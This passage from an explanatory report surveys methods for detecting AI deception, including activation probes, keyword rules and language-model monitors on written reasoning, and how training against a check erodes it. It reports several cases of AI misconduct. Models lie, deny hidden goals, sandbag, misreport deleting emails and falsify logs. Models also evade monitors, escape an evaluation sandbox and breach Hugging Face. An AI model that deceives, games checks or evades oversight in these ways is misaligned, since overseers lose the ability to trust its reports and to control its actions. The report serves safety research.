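Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit when tested on rivals, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. But a probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be read from them.

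Suppose a developer writes the rule "alarm if the probe's reading of the true bit differs from the model's answer". The bit is 1, and the model tells a rival that it is 0. A probe that tracks the truth reads 1 and triggers the alarm, but a probe that tracks the prescribed answer reads 0, which matches the lie, so there is no alarm. With the second probe, the rule would miss every lie of this kind, even though its wording is correct and it would never raise a false alarm when the model answers an ally.

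Testing on more honest conversations doesn't expose the problem. In another experiment with the same kind of game, Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama 3.1 8B that both got every new ally trial right. On the same rival trials, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. However, training on allies alone doesn't always produce a bad probe. Such probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 in two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was.

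Mixed training examples remove the ambiguity, but they have to include labelled lies, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. The mixed probe also trained on about 700 examples, compared with about 350 for the ally probe, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. The prompt also states the bit, so a probe could read a copy of it. Jayabahu partly addressed this with a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A mixed probe could still read the bit, though only from deeper layers. However, no model lied reliably in that version. The study does not establish that aliasing caused the below-chance scores that other researchers have reported.

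### Which examples count as deception?

Every result so far depends on correctly labelled examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need of strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

Some misleading behaviour is closer to a reflex than a plan. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. Smith and colleagues describe a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of some nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. Researchers cannot tell from the summaries alone whether it planned to fool the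 monitor or merely picked up a habit of wording that earned rewards. To find out, they would have to change the situation and see how the model responds.

Role-play also makes some labels ambiguous. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that all the documents were secure, which counts as dishonest on this benchmark. But it also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, the larger and newer ones rated most of the MASK prompts implausible. A detector that does not flag this response may be right, so poor scores on MASK could partly reflect bad labels. Kumar's probes trained on MASK itself separated its two labels perfectly, but the difference they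 detected need not be deception.

A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, asking it to stop role-playing almost always worked. If the instruction really changed Gemini's belief about its identity, then calling itself Qwen was not a lie. Smith and colleagues count a model as believing something to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. This definition is hard to apply to language models because their apparent beliefs change easily with the prompt, and nobody is sure what aims to attribute to them.

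Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the labelling problem. One is to look for any statement the model believes is false, whatever its motive. Such statements are much easier to elicit than strategic deception, but a detector for them will miss statements that are true but misleading. Labelling them also still requires knowing what the model believes. For example, a model that gives wrong answers after a trigger may believe those answers, because it has learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

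A model's written reasoning can also provide labels, since a written intention to deceive someone leaves little doubt. But this method labels all unwritten deception as honest. A detector could then score perfectly on these labels by recognising talk of deception, and still miss any deception the model doesn't write about.

Researchers cannot conclusively test a detector by planting the behaviour it should detect, because a model trained to say false things may not come to believe them. Training on documents that present a false claim as fact sometimes implants the belief, but not always. If researchers also train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer check for it by asking the model.

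Studying agents in realistic tasks gives better evidence of what they believe, because their actions can contradict their words. But these tasks also allow more innocent explanations for a false report, and current models may rarely deceive strategically in them. Researchers could also train detectors on simple cases and hope they work on serious ones. Smith and colleagues accept that this may succeed, but point out that nobody could confirm it without examples of serious deception.

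### Tests on agents

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents doing realistic chores, such as handling email and shopping, in simulated applications. The agents faced some pressure, such as a conflicting order or a broken file. A language model then compared each agent's report with the record of its actions. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro had used up its search quota and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones.

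A probe for such false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, which suggests that it would be useful in practice. The share of false claims it caught depended heavily on the threshold:

| Share of harmless turns above the threshold | Runs with false claims that the probe caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many lies if a few harmless cases score very high. Suppose 2% of harmless cases score above every lie and the rest score below every lie. The AUROC is then 0.98, but the detector catches no lies at a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate.

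The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 37 positive runs. Zhang and colleagues also had to replay the Gemini models' transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probe its activations instead of those of the Gemini models. The probe could therefore only have detected how GLM-4.7-Flash represents a report that conflicts with the record, not any plan that led to the report.

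The strongest results so far come from FAR.AI. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) looked for statements that a model believes to be false, whether or not the model intended to deceive. They assembled 163,016 training examples of 28 kinds, almost all of which could be labelled from the transcript or from well-known facts. To check an agent's action, they insert a question, such as whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for. They score the activations once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", then subtract one score from the other to remove any part that comes from the general context rather than the answer.

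The probes were tested on agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's task. In 14 scenarios from a benchmark called SHADE-Arena, the best probe on the model Qwen3.5-397B had an AUROC of 0.987 at recognising steps towards the hidden task, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The difference was larger at a threshold strict enough to keep the false alarm rate at 1%. There, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of these steps than a monitor based on the model Kimi K3, across this benchmark and a second one. Running the probes also cost far less.

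Moustafa and colleagues found that mixing types of lies never gave the best result, but Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes kept improving as the researchers added varied examples. The size of the training set may explain the difference, since Moustafa and colleagues used 1,000 examples and Hollinsworth and colleagues used between 3,000 and about 153,000 in this test. The inserted question may also help, because it turns many kinds of misbehaviour into the same kind of lie, a false "no". This is a version of the shared step from the theory section, but here the researchers create it.

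### Identical denials

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested whether probes could detect lies that nobody could recognise from the text. They used eight models, each with a planted hidden goal that it had learned to deny. They asked each model about its own goal and about goals it did not have. The models denied both, but lied only when denying their own goal. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, Cooney and colleagues (2026) had earlier found probes ineffective in this setting.

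The model with the lowest score had a hidden goal of doing badly at mathematics. The probe's AUROC on this model rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the model doing badly on purpose. The researchers suggest that without the example, the model may not believe that it has the goal, so its denial is not a lie. Even if so, a developer who relied on the probe would still have missed a model that does badly on purpose.

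Another of the eight models shows the same limitation more clearly. It steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with customers on a free plan. When the prompt described a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials, with a false alarm rate of 2%. It caught only 2% of false denials when the prompt described a free customer, so an auditor posing as one would have found almost nothing.

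The results for hidden goals also depend less on activations than they first appear to. In a much simpler method, the researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

One of their tests used lies that no researcher had planted. Models developed in China often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, and the probes separated false answers from truthful ones with AUROCs of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model. This is good evidence that probes can detect falsehoods that arise from a company's ordinary training. But the test was easier than real use because it included only answers that another language model had judged clearly false or clearly truthful.

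### How much reliability to expect

Researchers disagree about how far developers can rely on such readings. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that nobody can yet show that a detector works on strategic deception, though they do not claim that detectors will fail. They argue that developers would need evidence that a detector works before taking a costly step, such as pausing a deployment because of an alarm.

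They also question whether deception has any consistent internal signature. As an extreme case, they imagine a model that is just a table of stored answers. Some of the answers might be deceptive, but the table would store them in the same way as the rest. A more realistic comparison is a chess program that often plays a certain type of attack. Each attack may emerge from the program's search through possible moves, without any component that represents attacks of that type.

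Anthropic was more hopeful in 2024, expecting that even in naturally deceptive models, producing similar outputs deceptively or honestly would probably involve different activations, though it called this an open question. Hollinsworth and colleagues go further and strongly recommend that developers use probes to monitor every potentially risky model they deploy, partly because probes can check actions that would be too expensive to check with a large language model.

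The 2026 results support the hopeful view that probes can carry over from artificial training examples to long agent tasks, an important point that poor transfer results earlier in the year had made doubtful. They do much less to answer the objections of Smith and colleagues. In the sabotage tests, the agents had been told to pursue the hidden task, so the text the model processed included that instruction. The political falsehoods arose without such instructions, but they may be closer to a trained habit than to a strategy.

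The two sides are also partly discussing different uses. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend probes for monitoring, but acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in realistic deployments. They are more cautious about using probes to audit a model before release, because a harmful persona that is inactive during the audit may leave nothing to detect. Smith and colleagues think even an imperfect detector could reduce risk if it carried any real signal.

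If a detector caught 94% of bad runs and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones, a developer could reasonably send every flagged run to a slower, more accurate check, which would examine only about 2% of the traffic. But if one run in 10,000 were bad, stopping the model at every alarm would interrupt more than 200 harmless runs for each bad one it caught.

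## Checks on written reasoning, and the effect of training against a check

Written reasoning is ordinary text, so a developer can search it for keywords directly, whereas a rule on activations depends on a learned detector. When a keyword rule flags a passage, anyone can see why. The rule still fails if a model phrases its plans in ways the developer did not expect, or leaves out what drives its answers.

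### Keywords and meaning

The phrase rule from the first section flags a coding model's written reasoning if it contains both "hardcode" and "test case". The table shows the rule's results on three invented lines.

| Line of reasoning | Keyword rule | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll hardcode the answer to the test case, since nobody checks anything else." | Alarm | Alarm |
| "I won't hardcode the test case, because the user needs this for other strings." | Alarm | No alarm |
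| "They only try 'aba', so returning 'b' is enough." | No alarm | Alarm |

The rule gets only the first line right. A developer could exempt any text containing "won't", which would correct the result for the second line. But the rule would then miss "I won't bother with a general solution, I'll hardcode the test case".

A good language-model monitor should get all three lines right, because it can consider the whole sentence. In March 2025, OpenAI described using its model GPT-4o, with a simple prompt, to monitor a more advanced reasoning model during training. The reasoning model had to complete partly written programs so that they passed a set of automatic tests. The monitor received the reasoning model's written reasoning, actions and final output, and was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests.

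A drawback of a monitor is that nobody can state its decision rule. A false justification can also mislead it, as happened when the small Llama model approved `return "b"`.

### Three checks on the same text

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared keyword rules with language-model monitors on a large scale. Twelve models answered 498 questions with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. There were five types of hint, such as a professor's opinion or a claim that the model had given the same answer before. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which a model changed its answer to the hinted one, and used three methods to check whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint:

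- 38 hand-written patterns, which matched phrases such as "the professor suggested";
- the same patterns, followed by a vote among three language models on any text that no pattern matched;
- the language model Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

The patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases, the combined method in 82.6% and Claude in 69.7%. If the hint caused every change of answer, all 10,276 cases are cases of hint use, and the miss rates are 25.6%, 17.4% and 30.3%. By this standard, the keyword patterns did slightly better than Claude. (Some answers may have changed for other reasons, since any extra text can affect a model.)

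This result makes the patterns look better than they are, for two reasons. First, the comparison includes no cases in which a model ignored the hint, so it cannot measure false alarms, and a rule that flagged every response would have had a miss rate of zero. Second, the patterns' author knew in advance what the models might mention, which a developer looking for an unfamiliar trick would not. *Lie to Me* (2026), Young's companion study, explains that each type of hint had its own patterns.

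Many of the disagreements concern reasoning in which a model mentions that a professor favoured answer B, then says its own analysis of the chemistry also led to B. The keyword patterns match "professor suggested", but Claude took the analysis as evidence that the model had reached B independently and that the professor was incidental. In 883 cases with this type of hint, the combined method found an acknowledgement that Claude rejected, and the reverse happened in two.

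Young considers both readings defensible, because one concerns whether the text mentions the hint and the other whether the answer depends on it. But the models had given a different answer without the hint, so a claim of independent analysis is somewhat suspect. Such a claim doesn't affect the keyword patterns, which match only the phrase.

The patterns failed when models used vague wording. For example, none matched one model's statement that answer D seemed most consistent with "the expected format", which Claude recognised as an indirect reference to data attached to the question.

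The patterns' match rate also varied widely between models. They matched 97.5% of cases from Qwen3.5-27B but only 26.5% from Seed-1.6-Flash. Some of this gap reflects a real difference between the models, because Claude also found fewer acknowledgements in Seed's reasoning (39.7%) than in Qwen's (68.3%). But for Nemotron-Nano-9B the patterns matched 37.5% and Claude found 60.9%, so the patterns probably missed many acknowledgements because of how that model words them. A keyword rule's miss rate on one model may therefore not hold for another.

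Young's keyword results for the five types of hint average about 82% when weighted by the number of cases, but the reported overall figure is 74.4%, so one of the two must contain an error. The study has no human labels to show which method was right.

Cost is a fairly small obstacle. Claude's judgements cost $48.99, or about half a cent per case, so checking a million similar texts would cost about $4,800. The patterns cost practically nothing. Young recommends using at least two methods and reporting the range of their results.

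### How often the text mentions the cause

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported that the model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. Young's methods gave 74.8% to 94.8% for the same model. The studies used different prompts, checks and versions of DeepSeek-R1, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the spread is wide enough that a faithfulness figure is hard to interpret without a description of the check used to produce it.

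*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the written reasoning with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced a model:

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Both reasoning and answer | about 32.3% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Even a perfect check on the final answers would therefore catch only about a third of the cases, compared with nearly 88% for a perfect check on the reasoning. This is a strong argument for checking the reasoning. No check of the text could catch the remaining cases, roughly 12%, whether it uses a hand-written rule or a language model that judges the meaning.

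Besides omitting hints, models sometimes take illogical steps without admitting it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined answers with such steps, and the researchers asked models, in a separate conversation, to look for them in their own work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a clearly illogical step in its answers to all 13 questions where a person had confirmed an error. The researchers concluded that the strongest models are aware of these errors.

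The evidence for this is limited, because Claude also reported an illogical step in 40 of the other 56 questions. If it reported illogical steps at that rate whether or not there was an error, it would flag all 13 about 1% of the time. The result is therefore probably not luck, but recognising an error later does not prove that the model noticed it while writing.

### Whether hard tasks force a model to write

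The best theoretical reason to trust written reasoning is that a model cannot complete a long calculation without it. Activations pass through a fixed number of layers each time the model produces a fragment of text. Suppose a model has 100 layers and a plan takes 300 steps, where each step depends on the result of the previous one and takes at least one layer. The model cannot complete the plan while producing a single fragment, so it has to write something down and continue from there.

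*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) proposes basing a safety argument on this. A developer would first show that a model has no dangerous capabilities when it cannot write out its reasoning, and then show that monitoring can detect any dangerous capability that writing makes possible. This is a form of the shared-step reply from the theory section, with writing as the step that every dangerous plan must include.

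OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as deception. It reports that models which think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that monitors which see only actions and outputs do far worse than those which can also read the chain of thought. A smaller model that reasons at length can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computation. OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax.

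However, the argument does not cover undesired reasoning that is easy enough to do without writing it down. Writing `return "b"` takes very little planning, so a model might write out 300 honest steps towards a difficult program and decide to fake the last test in a single step that never appears in the text. The argument also shows only that the model must write something, not that a person or a monitor could understand it.

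*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's post, lists several reasons why monitorability may decline. Developers may reward shorter written reasoning, training may accidentally put pressure on it, larger models may need it less, and new designs may not use it. One such design has already caused a dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", so part of its reasoning is not in natural language.

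A model of this kind passes activations through some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a fragment. If the 100-layer model ran 50 of its layers four times, it could perform up to 250 steps in a row without writing anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that the original news report had caused undue alarm and that there were limits on how far the design went. It is unclear how much of Astra's reasoning this affects, but a keyword rule cannot search reasoning that never becomes text.

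### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's tests found that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model in September, Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. An earlier OpenAI post, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, described the lack of such control as reassuring.

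When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing and sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. It concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that require less reasoning. This fits the argument about hard tasks.

Shorter reasoning cannot fully explain the decline in monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's safety document for Astra, which reports that the model is less monitorable than Sol for most output lengths.

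OpenAI emphasises that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is better behaved overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This figure is hard to interpret because

flags = cases of misbehaviour × share of cases that the monitor catches,

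if one ignores false alarms. Flags would also halve if Astra misbehaved exactly as often as Sol and the share caught fell from 90% to 45%. Other alignment tests also found fewer violations, so the improvement is probably at least partly real, but a count of flags cannot establish its size when the model has become harder to monitor.

OpenAI treats the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend, as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. It also says the results show a need for auditing methods that don't rely only on written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, praises OpenAI's statements but argues that they seem to downplay how much monitorability has been lost.

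OpenAI repeated its position in November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring as one of four layers of protection and notes that a model is harder to monitor if it leaves an intention to cheat out of its reasoning. The other layers reduce the damage when monitoring misses something, provided they do not fail on the same cases.

### Alarms before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing whether the models could exploit flaws in software. To isolate them from the internet, it let them install software only through an internal server. The models found flaws in that server and used it to reach the internet and exchange messages.

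The technical report that OpenAI published in August describes three alarms:

| Date | What raised the alarm | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the internal network | Traced it to the evaluation and decided not to stop the run |
| 5 July | Monitoring detected trouble after the server failed | Took the server offline and fixed the known flaws; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
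| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity | Stopped the evaluation and linked it to the breach the next day |

The models breached Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, so two of the alarms came in time. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. People saw the early alarms but underestimated them, so a low miss rate would not have solved this problem. OpenAI's report acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

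None of the three alarms came from the models' written reasoning. OpenAI monitored such reasoning, but had focused on its staff's use of coding models rather than research runs like this one. The incident is therefore not an example of a model fooling a reasoning monitor.

The models' work contained plenty for a monitor to find. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed about 1,300 records of that work with help from the research organisation Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) quotes one model's excitement at discovering "a shared message board" and other agents. A rule that searched for "message board" and "other agents" would have caught this line, but anyone was unlikely to have written such a rule before May, when the models began leaving messages for each other.

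OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team before the breach. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when the company later replayed the recorded activity, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the models escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. But OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in response to this incident, so the replay resembles testing a rule on the case that inspired it.

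An incident in September provides better evidence. A model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alarm three minutes later. According to Business Today, the system combines probes, language models that review reasoning and actions, and AI agents that investigate full records. One success does not show how often the system misses such behavior, or which of these parts was responsible for the detection.

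Records of a model's actions can also be wrong. METR found that models had falsified parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, always on a small scale, by making it appear that they had run a different command. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since they may concern different logs. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to verify it. Until this is resolved, anyone using a rule that compares a model's reasoning with its recorded actions should not assume that the record is accurate.

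Another case shows that a prepared list of tests can miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that existing evaluations had missed, which appeared during limited internal use of a long-running model. The company paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. Signatures in computer security improve in the same way, but this method works only if the first failures are visible and tolerable.

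### Inspection and training

A developer can use the same check for inspection or as a training signal. In inspection, the result goes to a person, who may stop a run, reject a model or look more closely, but the result does not change the model. In training, each alarm reduces the model's reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that alarms become rarer.

Alarms can become rarer because the undesired reasoning stops or because the check no longer detects it. Suppose an honest attempt at a coding task earns an average reward of 0.6, a faked result earns 1, and every alarm costs 1. If the check catches 95% of ordinary fakes and has a 1% false alarm rate, the average rewards are:

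- honest attempt: 0.6 − 0.01 = 0.59;
- fake that the check usually catches: 1 − 0.95 = 0.05;
- fake that the check never catches: 1 − 0 = 1.

A penalty for failing the check makes honesty score higher than the usual kind of fake, as the developer intended. But a fake that the check can't detect scores higher still, so if the model produces one during training, the algorithm will reinforce it. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that training a model against a monitor had led it to conceal its intent.

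A larger example shows how this can undermine a good check. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, 200 of them bad, and a check that catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones. Used once, the check passes 10 bad models and 792 good ones, an excellent result that reduces the share of bad models from 20% to 1.2%.

If the misses were independent, running the check again on the 10 bad models that passed would leave an average of 0.5 of them. But all 10 may have passed for the same reason, such as phrasing their plans in a way that no keyword matches. In that case, repeating the check would remove none of them.

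Suppose the developer retrains every rejected model until it passes. Retraining might fix 152 of the 190 bad models that the check caught and leave the other 38 still bad but no longer caught by the check. This split is invented. The 8 good models that the check wrongly rejected also eventually pass.

| Procedure | Bad models that pass | Good models that pass | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 200 | 800 | 20% |
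| One check, rejects discarded | 10 | 792 | 1.2% |
| Two checks with independent errors, rejects discarded | 0.5 | 784 | 0.06% |
| Same check twice with a shared blind spot, rejects discarded | 10 | 792 | 1.2% |
| One check, rejects retrained until they pass | 48 | 952 | 4.8% |

Retraining leaves far fewer bad models than having no check, and more usable models than discarding the rejects. But all 1,000 models now pass, including the 48 bad ones, so the check's miss rate has risen from 5% to 100%. A developer who kept quoting the 5% figure would expect the check to catch nearly all the bad models.

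Keyword rules are especially poor training signals because the model can satisfy them just by changing its wording. A check that covers more of the possible mechanisms leaves fewer undetected ones that training could reinforce, although it may still miss some.

### Keeping some checks out of training

A check that was not used in training can reveal problems that the training check no longer detects. Suppose the developer applies a second check with a different blind spot to the 1,000 retrained models. If it catches 36 of the 48 bad models and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, the developer gets about 46 alarms, most of them correct, while the first check gives none. A large difference between the two results is a warning that the models may have learned to pass the first check without improving.

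OpenAI has adopted part of this idea. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any reward-based frontier training run continues. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the post's guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so the reward would not depend directly on it. Developers would still penalise models for exploiting their test environments. A separate live monitor would look for misbehaviour, alert staff and automatically pause the run.

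The Hugging Face records offer some indirect support for this separation. METR found that models tried to disguise how they had obtained their answers because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check. OpenAI reports that the models described these attempts very explicitly in their written reasoning. The models thus tried to hide their methods where they expected it to affect their score, while their reasoning stayed readable. Neither report tested whether the reasoning stayed readable because graders had not judged it.

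Developers who hold a check back from training cannot penalise the explicit plans to cheat that they find in a model's reasoning. They have to detect the cheating in the model's actions or change the tasks that encouraged it, both of which are harder. In the meantime, the model may continue to earn rewards for cheating. OpenAI's report on the incident describes a model that copied a hidden reference program during training and received a reward for it.

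Hiding the reasoning from graders also does not remove all pressure on it. *Monitoring Monitorability* warns about accidental and indirect pressure, some of which can come from developers' own decisions. If a developer retrains a model whenever the second check fires and keeps the first version that passes, the check becomes a slower training signal. To keep the check useful, the developer has to find the cause when it fires, then confirm the repair with evidence other than a pass on the same check.

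Hand-written rules have the advantage that a person can write one in minutes after training has finished, so training cannot have adjusted the model to that particular rule. Such a rule works best if its author has not seen the training checks and looks for a different sign of the same reasoning. If the new rule is another list of words for cheating, it will probably miss the same cases as the old one.
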